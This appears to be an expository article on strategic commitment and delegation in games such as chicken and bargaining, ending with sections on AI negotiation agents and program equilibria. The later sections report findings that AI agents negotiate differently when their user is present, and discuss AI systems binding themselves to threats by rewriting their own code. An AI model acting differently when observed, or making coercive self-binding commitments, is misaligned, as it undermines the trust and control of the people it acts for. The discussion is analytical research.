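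## Hiring an aggressive agent to act in one's place

A sane leader who pretends to be mad may fail to convince the opponent. It can be easier to put someone in charge who really would fight. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "it may also be rational for a rational player to select irrational agents". An ordinary person will also take the hard line if paid to. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. A *principal* hires an *agent* to act in their place, and gives the agent different goals from their own in order to change what a rival does.

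### A driver with a bonus

Suppose Alice hires Carol to drive for her in a game of chicken. Carol gets the same payoffs as Alice, including −10 in a crash, but Alice also pays her a bonus *b* for going straight. If Bob swerves, Carol gets 1 + *b* by going straight and 0 by swerving. If Bob goes straight, she gets *b* − 10 by going straight and −1 by swerving. If *b* is more than 9, going straight is her best move whatever Bob does. If Bob sees the contract, he swerves and Alice gets 1.

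Alice gains only 2 by winning instead of yielding, but she can still offer Carol a bonus above 9. Carol expects to earn the bonus, so Alice can cut Carol's fixed wage by the same amount. In effect, Carol then forfeits that amount if she swerves. The bonus can also be smaller if Carol bears only part of the consequences. If she bears a tenth of each gain and loss, any bonus above 0.9 is enough.

A bonus that is too small can hurt Alice. Suppose the game would otherwise end in the mixed equilibrium, and Alice offers a bonus of 1. Carol is then willing to randomise only if Bob goes straight 20% of the time instead of 10%. Carol still goes straight 10% of the time, which keeps Bob willing to randomise. Alice therefore averages −0.3 instead of −0.1, before she pays the bonus. As the bonus approaches 9, this average falls towards −1.9, and just above 9 it jumps to 1.

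Bob can hire a driver on the same terms. If both hire drivers, neither driver will swerve and the cars crash. If neither does, Alice and Bob drive themselves and each have an expected payoff of −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium.

| | Bob drives himself | Bob hires an aggressive driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice drives herself** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice hires an aggressive driver** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

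Hiring is therefore another game of chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each side hires a driver about 11% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.2. The two sides crash about 2% of the time, twice as often as they would if neither could hire a driver.

### Managers who want to sell more

Economists first worked out the theory for companies, whose owners usually leave decisions to managers. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) concluded that when a few firms compete, owners who care only about profit can earn more by paying their managers for something else as well, such as sales.

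*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000) provides an example. Two firms make the same product at no cost, and its price is 60 minus the number of units they produce together. If both managers maximise profit, each makes 20 units, the price is 20 and each firm earns 400. If one owner instead pays a visible bonus that makes each unit sold worth an extra 12 to the manager, that manager will make 28 units. The rival manager, facing a lower price, does best to cut output to 16. The price falls to 16, so the aggressive firm earns 448 and its rival 256.

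If both owners offer the bonus, each manager makes 24 units and each firm earns 288. An owner who doesn't match a rival's bonus earns only 256. Each owner does better to offer the bonus whatever the other does, but both end up poorer than if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the choice of drivers is a game of chicken. Having two aggressive managers lowers profits, but a firm loses more by giving way, so an owner has no reason to hold back after seeing a rival hire one.

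### When to hire a gentler agent

An aggressive agent is useful only if the rival responds to aggression by giving way. Economists call two players' actions *strategic substitutes* if more of one makes the other player want to do less, and *strategic complements* if it makes the other player want to do more. Output in the example above is a strategic substitute. So is going straight in chicken, because if the other driver goes straight with probability *p*, the gain from going straight instead of swerving is 1 − 10*p*, which falls as *p* rises.

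Prices are usually strategic complements. If one shop raises its prices, its competitor can raise prices too, and both make more money. An owner should therefore hire a manager who prefers high prices. Sklivas found that delegation makes firms that compete on quantity behave more competitively, and firms that compete on price behave more like a cartel.

*Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) gives a formula for how far to distort the agent's goals. Each principal's payoff is *ax* − *dx*² + *cxy*, where *x* is their own side's action and *y* is the other side's. An agent maximises λ times their own principal's payoff plus (1 − λ) times the other principal's. In equilibrium, both principals choose λ = 1 − *c*/(2*d*). When the actions are substitutes (*c* < 0), λ is above 1, so the agent wants the other principal's payoff to be low. When they are complements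 (*c* > 0), λ is below 1, so the agent gives some weight to the other principal's payoff.

### Delegates in lawsuits and lobbying

In a *contest*, such as a lawsuit or lobbying, people spend money or effort to win a prize and lose what they spend whether or not they win. Baik and In-Gyu Kim brought delegation into the theory of contests in 1997. They gave two reasons to hire a delegate: to commit oneself and to buy more skill than one has. According to *Information Acquisition in Rent-seeking Contests with a Common Value*, a delegate in their model is more skilled in that the same effort raises the chance of winning by more.

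Suppose Alice and Bob compete for a prize of $120, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. If they fight for themselves, each spends $30 and wins half the time, so each expects $30 after costs. Now suppose both must hire equally skilled delegates. *Equilibrium Contingent Compensation in Contests with Delegation* (Baik, 2007) proves that in equilibrium the delegates are paid only if they win. Here, each principal promises $40, and each delegate spends only $10. Each principal expects $40, half of the remaining $80, and each delegate expects $10 after costs. Alice would not gain by promising $60, because her delegate would win 60% of the time but she would keep only $60 of the prize, or $36 on average.

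Delegation here makes both sides less aggressive, because each delegate fights for a third of the prize. Brandauer and Englmaier (2006), in *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups*, also found that delegation can reduce the resources used up in a contest. But neither side would choose to hire a delegate who was no more skilled than they were. If Alice fights for herself while Bob hires a delegate, Bob's best offer is about $50.

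| | Bob fights for himself | Bob hires a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice fights for herself** | $30, $30 | $60, $21 |
| **Alice hires a delegate** | $21, $60 | $40, $40 |

Each side does better by fighting in person, whatever the other does, so both end up with $30 instead of $40. But if a delegate's effort counts more than twice as much as the principal's own, each side does better by hiring a delegate, whatever the other does, and both end up with $40.

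Commitment doesn't affect this result. When both sides are spending the same amount, a small increase by one doesn't change what the other wants to spend, so neither principal gains by showing the rival a more aggressive contract. Each would promise $40 even if the contracts were secret. Secrecy matters when the sides are unequal. *Contests with Bilateral Delegation* (Baik and Kim, 2014) found that when players value the prize differently, hiding the contracts narrows the gap between what the two delegates are promised.

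### Secret contracts and changes of mind

Like any commitment, the bonus works only if Bob knows about it. A secret bonus above 9 can't help Alice. If Bob is going to swerve, Carol would go straight even without the bonus. If he is going to go straight, the bonus causes a crash that Carol would otherwise have avoided. Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts can't change the equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

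Alice could show Bob the contract, but she might also have signed another one promising Carol the same bonus for swerving. With that second contract, Carol could swerve and lose nothing. Alice could also make the offer after Bob has gone straight, if there is time. Both she and Carol would prefer it to a crash, however large the original bonus. The contract commits Alice only if she can't change it, or can't reach Carol, before the cars meet.

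Inaccurate reports cause a related problem. Huck and colleagues cite Bagwell's (1995) result that any noise in what the second player observes can remove the advantage of moving first. Suppose Bob is certain that Alice has not hired an aggressive driver, but he hears a report that she has. If reports are sometimes wrong, he can treat this one as a mistake and go straight. Alice expects this, so she has no reason to hire one.

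Katz also partly answered the objection. The two conditions usually don't hold, and when they don't, contracts contain terms that deal with effort and risk. These terms can commit the agent as a side effect. For instance, drivers might refuse to work for Alice unless she insured them against injury. An insured driver has less to fear from a crash and so less reason to swerve. Bob can work this out without reading the contract. Alice can't easily cancel the insurance, because then she would have no driver.

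Another answer is that some contracts are public. American companies have to disclose how they pay their executives, and Bloomfield used this in a dissertation at the University of Chicago to test whether firms tie executives' pay to revenue in order to commit themselves. As Potters and Yang summarise the results, such pay is more common in concentrated industries where firms compete on quantity, but only after the disclosure rule came in, and there was no such effect where firms compete on price. The theory predicts this pattern, but Potters and Yang caution that researchers often can't measure the contracts or the type of competition well, and that pay and the way firms compete may each influence the other.

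### Delegation in the laboratory

Experimenters can control who sees the contract. Huck and colleagues had 72 students play the market described above, half as owners and half as managers. In each of 15 simulated years, the owners chose between paying for profit only and adding the sales bonus, and everyone saw their choices. In theory, owners always add the bonus. In the experiment, they added it in 16% to 27% of cases, depending on how firms were matched.

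The owners were right not to offer the bonus. When only one manager had a bonus, the other should have cut output to 16 but produced between 21 and 23 on average. In the version with fixed pairs of firms, owners who offered the bonus when their rival did not earned 293 on average, less than the 400 each owner would get if neither manager had a bonus and both produced 20 units. Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than their rivals and were willing to give up some of their own earnings to prevent it.

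Students who refused to yield gave up little. In the payoff table they saw, a manager whose aggressive rival made 28 units would earn 33 points by yielding and 31 by producing 20 units, which would cut the rival's earnings from 67 to 55. In chicken, a driver who refuses to yield loses 9 and takes 11 from the other driver, so spite is a much less likely reason for standing firm.

Potters and Yang ran a similar experiment with 180 participants, in which principals could choose any weight λ from 0 to 2.

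| Type of game | Predicted average λ | Observed average λ | Principals choosing λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 1.4 | 1.38 | 74% |
| Complements | 0.6 | 1.19 | about 60% |

When actions were substitutes, as they are in chicken, principals made their agents about as aggressive as the theory predicts. When actions were complements, the theory predicts that principals will make their agents considerate, but they made them slightly aggressive. The agents in those games cooperated more than their incentives implied, so the principals did not need to encourage cooperation. Potters and Yang note that earlier experiments on games with substitutes had also disagreed, since principals made their agents more aggressive in a 2016 study by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues but not in Huck and colleagues' experiment.

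Agents can also help in ways unrelated to commitment. In an *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, even though the delegate committed them to nothing. An experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher (2011) suggests one reason is that people who make unfair offers through a delegate can shift the blame and avoid punishment.

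Responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate whose contract the proposer could not see. Fershtman and Gneezy explain that proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Proposers expect a delegate in this position to accept anything better than nothing.

### Preferences as inherited agents

Evolution can produce aggressive agents without anyone hiring them. In economists' *indirect evolutionary approach*, people inherit preferences and act on them, but their actual payoffs determine how many descendants they leave. Someone who enjoys going straight might therefore do well in chicken, like a Hawk that everyone recognises, even though the enjoyment adds nothing to their payoffs.

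Suppose everyone in a population plays the mixed equilibrium and averages −0.1, and then a few people are born who always prefer to go straight. If others can see this preference, they swerve, so the fearless people get 1 and their numbers grow. But fearless people crash when they meet each other. If they make up a share *s* of the population, they average 1 − 11*s*, while ordinary people average −0.1 − 0.9*s*. The two averages are equal when *s* is about 11%, the same figure as in the hiring game.

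Spite also works, because someone who subtracts more than 9/11 (about 82%) of the other driver's payoff from their own will always go straight. Potters and Yang cite work by Bester and Güth and by Possajennikov, which found that in economic games more generally, spiteful preferences are evolutionarily stable when actions are substitutes and altruistic ones are when actions are complements. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) found that in almost every game, a player can gain by maximizing something other than their true payoffs.

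But visible aggression doesn't necessarily last. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) found that if people can inherit any preferences and others can observe them, a stable outcome must be efficient. In chicken, if everyone behaves the same way, the efficient outcome is for everyone to swerve, which gives each of them 0. A mixture of fearless and ordinary people averages less than that. New arrivals who swerved when they met each other, but otherwise behaved like ordinary people, would do better than the ordinary people.

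People who swerve with each other are still vulnerable to fearless people, but they could keep them out by going straight against anyone they can see is fearless. While fearless people are rare, they crash in almost every encounter, and the others hardly ever do. But once no fearless people are left, someone who would swerve against them does just as well as someone who would go straight, so nothing keeps the willingness to crash common.

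If nobody can observe preferences, Dekel and colleagues found that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A fearless person then has no advantage, because others can't tell whom to avoid. This is the evolutionary counterpart of Katz's result about secret contracts.

### Telling an AI agent how to bargain

People can now hand a negotiation to an AI system and choose its instructions, which gives researchers another way to see whether people choose aggressive agents. So far the evidence is mixed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. It also describes a game in which groups had to reach a shared goal or risk a loss, and they succeeded more often when their members programmed an agent or picked a ready-made one. But it also cites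 studies in which delegation made people more selfish or more likely to cheat. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) likewise cites evidence that people behave more dishonestly when they delegate to AI.

It also isn't clear that aggressive instructions work. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), employees in the company's San Francisco office spent a week buying and selling things through copies of its AI model, Claude. Each person told Claude their prices and how to negotiate, with some asking for politeness and others for hard bargaining. The agents closed 186 deals. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that asking for hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, what sellers earned or what buyers paid.

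A result from 186 deals can't rule out a small effect. There is also reason to expect little from such an instruction, because it specifies only a style, and an agent can bargain harshly and then accept the same price. A binding minimum price that the buyer can verify would be much closer to Carol's contract.

In an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025), cited in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the results of delegated negotiations still varied substantially with whom the agent represented. This is compatible with the Project Deal result, since people can differ in the prices they set or the details they give as well as in how aggressive they ask the agent to be. Training also limits what an instruction can do. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) attributes the failures of AI delegates to the difference between the goals used to train general assistants and those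 a negotiator needs.

Many people like to keep the option of overruling their agent, and in chicken that option makes an aggressive agent unconvincing. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) let people in a group negotiation use AI as an advisor, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. They preferred the advisor but did best with the delegate. When people had the final say, they often changed or ignored good proposals. The delegate's advantage came from better proposals, so the experiment doesn't show that binding oneself helped. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that AI agents negotiate differently when their user is present.

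## What happens when both sides can bind themselves

Hiring an aggressive driver, burning a bridge or publishing Always Straight helps only if the other side hasn't also bound itself. In Schelling's imagined culture, both sides can end up bound when their letters cross in the post.

Suppose the house buyer writes "$16,000, cross my heart" and, before the letter arrives, the seller writes "$19,000, cross my heart". Both have to keep their word, so there is no sale, although both would have gained from any price between $15,000 and $20,000. Either one would have gotten the price they named if the other had written a few days later.

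### Two drivers who may both commit

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing chicken and decide at the same moment whether to try to commit to going straight. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and both drivers learn the results before they meet. A committed driver goes straight and an uncommitted one swerves.

If both try, they crash with probability *q*². Each is as likely to win as to yield, so those payoffs cancel and each expects −10*q*². If only Bob tries, Alice has to yield whenever he succeeds, so she expects −*q* and he expects *q*. If neither tries, both get 0.

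| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Both try | Hold back while the other tries | Try while the other holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.001 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5% | −0.025 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | −10 | −1 | 1 |

If the other driver holds back, trying is always better. If the other driver also tries, trying is better only when −10*q*² is greater than −*q*, which means that *q* is below 0.1. In that case, each driver does better to try whatever the other does, so both try and end up slightly worse off than if neither had, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

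Above the threshold, the best reply to an attempt is to hold back, so the choice of whether to try is itself a game of chicken. It has two equilibria in which one driver tries and the other doesn't, and a mixed one in which each tries with probability 1/(10*q*). If attempts always succeed, each driver tries 10% of the time, and if they succeed half the time, each tries 20% of the time. Either way, each driver ends up committed 10% of the time, they crash 1% of the time, and each expects −0.1. These figures are the same as in ordinary chicken, so a more reliable way to commit doesn't help the drivers in this equilibrium.

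If two uncommitted drivers play the mixed equilibrium instead of swerving, the threshold rises only from 10% to about 10.9%. The severity of the crash matters much more. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as losing face, the threshold is 0.1%.

### Dividing a sum of money

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's argument into a formal game in 1982. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each can stand firm or back down and take a penalty. Each learns the size of their own penalty only after making a demand, and does not learn the other's. Crawford showed that talks between two rational people can fail, and that some risk of failure is unavoidable when commitments are unlikely to hold.

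*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reproduces this result in a simpler model. A side that backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole prize, and the larger loss has probability *q*. The model always has an equilibrium in which talks fail with probability *q*². If *q* is below one-half, every equilibrium has some risk of failure.

To see why people take the risk, suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100 and would split it equally if neither were committed. Each can try to commit to taking everything, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success.

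| | Bob holds back | Bob tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice holds back** | $50, $50 | $25, $75 |
| **Alice tries to commit** | $75, $25 | $37.50, $37.50 |

Each side does better to try to bind itself, whatever the other does, and talks fail a quarter of the time, when both succeed. Someone who yields to a demand for all the money gets nothing, which is also what they get if the talks fail, so they lose nothing by risking failure. Drivers in chicken with the same 50% chance of success would have a reason to hold back, because a driver who yields gets −1 instead of the −10 from a crash.

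Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, added a small cost of attempting to commit. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* < 1, only one outcome survives when the bargainers rule out bad strategies step by step, and in it the talks fail with probability *q*². If attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them one side takes everything, and in the third conflict is very likely.

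The cost of committing makes compromise unstable. If Alice commits to taking half, Bob can get the other half by waiting, so he has no reason to pay for a commitment. But if Bob is waiting, Alice does better to commit to taking everything. In the $100 example, suppose commitments always succeed and cost $1. In the equilibrium where both sides randomize, each commits 98% of the time and talks fail about 96% of the time.

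An earlier version, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), concluded that the only alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other. This conclusion assumes that a commitment is equally likely to hold whatever the two sides demand. In Dutta's model, which drops that assumption, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A larger demand then leaves the opponent with less to gain by conceding, which makes the opponent's commitment more likely to hold. Talks never fail if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

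Dutta's example is the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare, who clashed with the government over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. When they made their demands, nobody knew which side the public would support. Hazare drew such large crowds that he would have lost his credibility by backing down. The government had less sympathy to lose and gave way.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023) models negotiations that can continue after a failed round, where the cost of backing down rises with the amount conceded. Suppose each dollar conceded costs an extra $2, and Bob has asked for $50 of the $100. If Alice asks for $60, he has to concede $10, which costs him $20, and he keeps $20 of the $40 she offers. If she asks for $80, conceding would leave him $40 worse off than having no deal, so her demand commits him to standing firm. In this model, bargainers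 who know each other well enough to renegotiate a bad plan agree at once, while others may start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

### Commitments that rarely hold

Many public commitments are weak. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour issues. In July he accepted terms that crossed almost all his "red lines" in return for an €86 billion rescue package. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why politicians make such announcements when most observers doubt them, and suggests that opening positions influence the eventual compromise.

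In Tatur's model, a commitment holds only with a small probability. A bargainer whose commitment fails can still insist or compromise, and if both compromise, they meet in the middle. Suppose they are dividing $100, each commitment holds 5% of the time, and each side asks for $52.50. A bargainer who compromises expects about $49.88. Insisting has the same expected value, because it brings $52.50 unless the other side is committed, in which case it brings nothing. If both sides asked for more, insisting would be better and the compromise would break down.

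The two demands therefore stay close together, and talks fail only when both commitments hold, which happens 0.25% of the time. As commitments weaken, the outcome approaches an equal split, which here is the *Nash bargaining solution*, the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Both sides always try to commit in this model, as the drivers do when *q* is below 10%, and the attempts do little harm.

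### Waiting for the other side to give way

A crash ends a game of chicken, but negotiators whose demands clash can usually meet again. In 2014 Ellingsen and Miettinen extended their model to a negotiation without a deadline. Each commitment lasts until it fails by chance, and the negotiator can then make a new one. Both sides begin with incompatible demands, and they reach agreement once one side's commitment fails. This is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side loses by waiting but hopes that the other will stop first. If each commitment has a 10% chance of failing in each round, the negotiators wait a little over five rounds on average. The terms are more equal if commitments fail sooner.

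In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2020), each negotiator can try to commit to rejecting any proposal that gives them less than a certain share. Under a unanimity rule, delay is common and increases with the number of negotiators. If a proposal can pass without at least one of them, there is no delay, because the others can leave out a negotiator who demands too much. According to the abstract of a 2023 version, unanimity can avoid delay only if commitments are reliable enough and the group is small enough.

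A bargainer can also pretend to be unable to concede. Abreu and Gul (2000) analysed a negotiation in which each side might be obstinate and never lower its demand. Ordinary bargainers then gain by imitating obstinate ones. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 7*, explains that if only one side can build a reputation and its opponent is impatient, the side with the reputation gets as much as it would from its best commitment. When both sides can build reputations, the result is another war of attrition.

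Suppose Alice and Bob each demand $60 of $100, and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. A day's delay costs 1% of whatever they end up with. Giving in now yields $40, so waiting another day costs 40 cents. If the other side gives in, the one who waited gets an extra $20, so a 2% chance of that happening in a day is enough to make up for the delay. In equilibrium, each side therefore gives in at a rate of 2% a day.

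As long as neither side gives in, each looks more and more likely to be obstinate. That probability grows by about 2% a day and reaches 100% after about 230 days, by which time any ordinary bargainer has given in. An ordinary bargainer expects to get $40, no more than they would have got by conceding on the first day.

A small difference in reputation can decide the contest early. If Bob's chance of being obstinate is 3% and Alice's is still 1%, an ordinary Alice gives in at the start about two-thirds of the time. If Alice doesn't give in, her chance of being obstinate rises to 3% as well, and the war of attrition begins on equal terms. Dutta (2011) notes that Compte and Jehiel later found that reputations for obstinacy may have no effect if the bargainers have alternatives elsewhere.

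### Committing to a range of actions

Both sides might instead have commitments that never fail and don't themselves reduce a player's payoff. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, found that little changes if each player can only commit to a single action or stay completely flexible. If both commit, each must have chosen the best reply to the other's action, since otherwise one of them would have done better to commit to something else, so the pair of actions is an equilibrium of the original game. If only one commits, the result is the same as when that player moves first. In chicken, that is also one of the original equilibria, so the drivers still have to settle who yields.

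Players can reach more outcomes if they can rule out some actions and keep the rest. Bade and colleagues study this for games in which players choose from a continuous range, so their theorems don't cover chicken. The market from the delegation experiment, where the price is 60 minus the two firms' total output, shows how ruling out some actions makes more outcomes possible.

| | Firm A's output and profit | Firm B's output and profit |
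|---|---|---|
| Neither firm commits | 20 units, 400 | 20 units, 400 |
| A commits to 30 units | 30 units, 450 | 15 units, 225 |
| A commits to 24 units, B to at least 18 | 24 units, 432 | 18 units, 324 |

In the last row, B has limited how far it will yield. If A produced more than 24 units, B would still make 18, so the price would fall and A would earn less. B can't gain by changing its commitment either, given A's choice of 24. B does worse than if neither firm had committed, but much better than a firm that yields completely. A driver in chicken who can only swerve or go straight can't commit to yielding a little.

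Bade and colleagues also found that players usually can't reach efficient outcomes this way, and that letting them commit in several steps makes no difference. The firms in this market would earn 900 together if they limited total output to 30, but they earn 756 in the last row and 800 if neither commits.

### Commitment in the laboratory

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 students divided €12 in an ultimatum game. The proposer suggested a division and the responder set a minimum acceptable amount. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. In another, both could make binding commitments at the same time. Each student played 16 rounds against different opponents.

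A selfish responder who can commit should demand €10, because the proposer would get €2 without a deal. When both sides can commit, many outcomes are possible in theory. But a proposer who is at all uncertain about the responder's commitment does better not to commit, because waiting to see the responder's demand and then matching it is safer. The responder should therefore still demand €10.

Responders' commitments averaged about €6.40, close to an equal split, whereas seven proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game tried to keep €10 or more. When both sides could commit, proposers also did so, and by the end almost everyone was committing to €5 or €6.

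| Version of the game | What selfish responders should get | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | €0 | Proposers kept most of the money, and responders often refused small offers |
| Responder can commit | €10 | Responders committed to about half or slightly more |
| Both can commit | €10 | Both sides settled on committing to about half |

Responders still earned over €2 more in the final round when they could commit. Agreement also became more likely, by about 21 percentage points when only responders could commit and 26 points when both sides could. In the models of two-sided commitment, by contrast, the usual danger is that talks fail.

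Dislike of unequal outcomes can't fully explain these results, since proposers in the ordinary game were much greedier than responders who had the same advantage. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that people respond well to opponents who leave them room to choose, and want both sides to have similar opportunities. A responder who commits to demanding half prevents a selfish offer while leaving the proposer an acceptable one. The students also had an obvious fair split to settle on and several rounds to find it. In chicken, a driver who commits to the fair outcome by promising to swerve gives the other driver a reason to go straight.

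People may also care less about the danger of a collision than theory assumes. Chlaß and Miettinen cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders' commitments didn't depend on whether they knew about the proposer's commitment.

### Commitment races between agents that can change themselves

In the models above, everyone commits at a set time and knows who the opponent is. An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure could commit at any time, even before it knows whom it will face. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, warned that such agents may get into a *commitment race*, in which each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done.

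The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to threats they believe. A responder in chicken is a coward in this sense, and a designer who reads the responder and then submits Always Straight is a bully. Concern for reputation often restrains such behaviour, as when a child refuses to hand over lunch money because the bully would come back for more, but it may not when the stakes are high enough.

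In this argument, who commits first depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it decides, not on clock time. Suppose Bob decides on Monday but has already worked out that Alice will commit on Tuesday. If he makes the best reply, he yields, even though she hasn't committed yet. If he instead decides on Wednesday without knowing what she did, he may commit to going straight, and then they crash.

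An agent can lose by thinking too long, because it may discover the other agent's commitment and then have reason to yield to it. This gives every agent a reason to commit before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. Agents that reason updatelessly, by following the policy that would have looked best before they learned anything, don't escape the problem, because adopting this approach is, in Kokotajlo's comparison, like making many commitments at once.

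Even commitments meant to prevent bullying can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

Suppose Alice and Bob could each gain up to 100 from a deal. Alice can gain the first 50 without reducing Bob's gain, but each further point she gets lowers his by 2. The Nash solution gives Alice 50 and Bob 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 67. If Alice has committed to fight unless she gets 67, and Bob has committed to fight unless he gets 100, they fight, although either division would have been better for both than no deal.

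Costly fights over threats are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo argues that people can seldom bind themselves for long, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. The post gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't carry out the threat, but a machine might be able to carry out one like it. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem.

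Sufficiently capable agents might avoid the race. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that such an agent has no need to hurry, because it only has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, and it can refuse to simulate the other until then. It can also choose a moderate commitment, so that a clash does limited damage. In the essay's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie and to destroying part of the other's share if the other takes too much. The punishments leave each with 47%. By the same rule, two agents that each demanded 60% would end up with 20% each, so the method works only if they guess each other's demands fairly well.

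The author soon found a possible flaw. An agent could make an exception for any opponent that had committed without knowing about the exception. Yielding to such an opponent avoids a fight and, on this reasoning, doesn't encourage anyone to commit, because the opponent's decision didn't depend on the exception. But if agents reason this way, an agent that commits blindly wins, and the race may begin again. The author also came to doubt that an agent could avoid accidentally forming an accurate picture of its opponent.

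*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) distinguishes this problem from ones that capable agents could solve more easily. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can commit to cooperating if the other does, and both prefer the result to mutual defection. In chicken and the ultimatum game, the players may disagree about which good outcome to aim for, and each may commit early to get its own way. Two drivers who both want to avoid a crash still have to decide who will swerve, unless they can withdraw commitments that clash.

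## Which programs avoid being the one who yields

A designer who can't commit first can still decide how a program responds to an opponent that has already committed. Always Straight never yields, but it crashes into every opponent that won't yield either. Other programs swerve for some opponents and go straight against the rest, and their choice of which opponents to swerve for determines how often they yield and how often they crash.

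### What programs can achieve in theory

In 2004 Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, which in game theory is a statement of everything that equilibria can achieve. As Cooper and colleagues restate it, a program equilibrium can give the players any pair of payoffs that some pair of strategies produces, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. If both programs can read the same random numbers, the payoffs can also be any average of the game's outcomes that meets this minimum.

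The minimax payoff in chicken is −1, and the payoff pairs that qualify fill a triangle with corners at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The triangle includes a win for either side, mutual swerving and mixtures of these outcomes. It also includes results that are bad for both designers. For example, two programs could use the same random number so that both go straight one time in ten and both swerve otherwise. Each designer then averages −1, and neither gains by submitting a different program.

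All these equilibria can use the same threat. Each program checks whether the other's text is the expected one, plays its part if it is, and goes straight if it isn't. A designer who submits anything else gets at most −1. The threat doesn't lower either designer's payoff unless someone triggers it, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't count the loss to the designer whose program carries it out.

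Players in Chicken don't need the shared random numbers for this. Mutual swerving gives each player exactly the average of winning and yielding, so independent choices can produce every payoff pair in the triangle. For example, if Alice goes straight half the time and Bob always swerves, she averages 0.5 and he averages −0.5.

The theorem doesn't help designers choose among these equilibria. If Alice submits her half of an equilibrium she likes and Bob submits his half of a different one, both text checks fail and the programs crash.

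### Five programs and how they meet

The *copy-only program* swerves if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise goes straight. It adapts Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma to chicken. The *fair program* swerves if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will swerve against it and otherwise goes straight. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the original version FairBot, and Critch and colleagues studied a version that limits the length of the proofs it considers.

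All this work concerns the prisoner's dilemma, but as Duclaux and colleagues point out, such programs refer only to actions and never to payoffs. The fair program therefore does the same thing against Always Straight in both games, if swerving takes the place of cooperating. The responder's best reply, however, depends on the payoffs of chicken, so its results come from the definitions and arguments below, not from these papers.

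The table gives the payoff of the program in each row. It assumes that proof searches have no length limit, that all programs use the same formal system, and that the system proves only true statements. Where an entry has two numbers, the first is for a responder that swerves by default and the second is for one that goes straight by default.

| Own program | Against Always Straight | Against Always Swerve | Against a responder | Against copy-only | Against fair |
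|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Straight** | −10 | 1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| **Always Swerve** | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Responder** | −1 | 1 | 0 or −10 | −1 | −1 or −10 |
| **Copy-only** | −10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| **Fair** | −10 | 0 | 1 or −10 | −10 | 0 |

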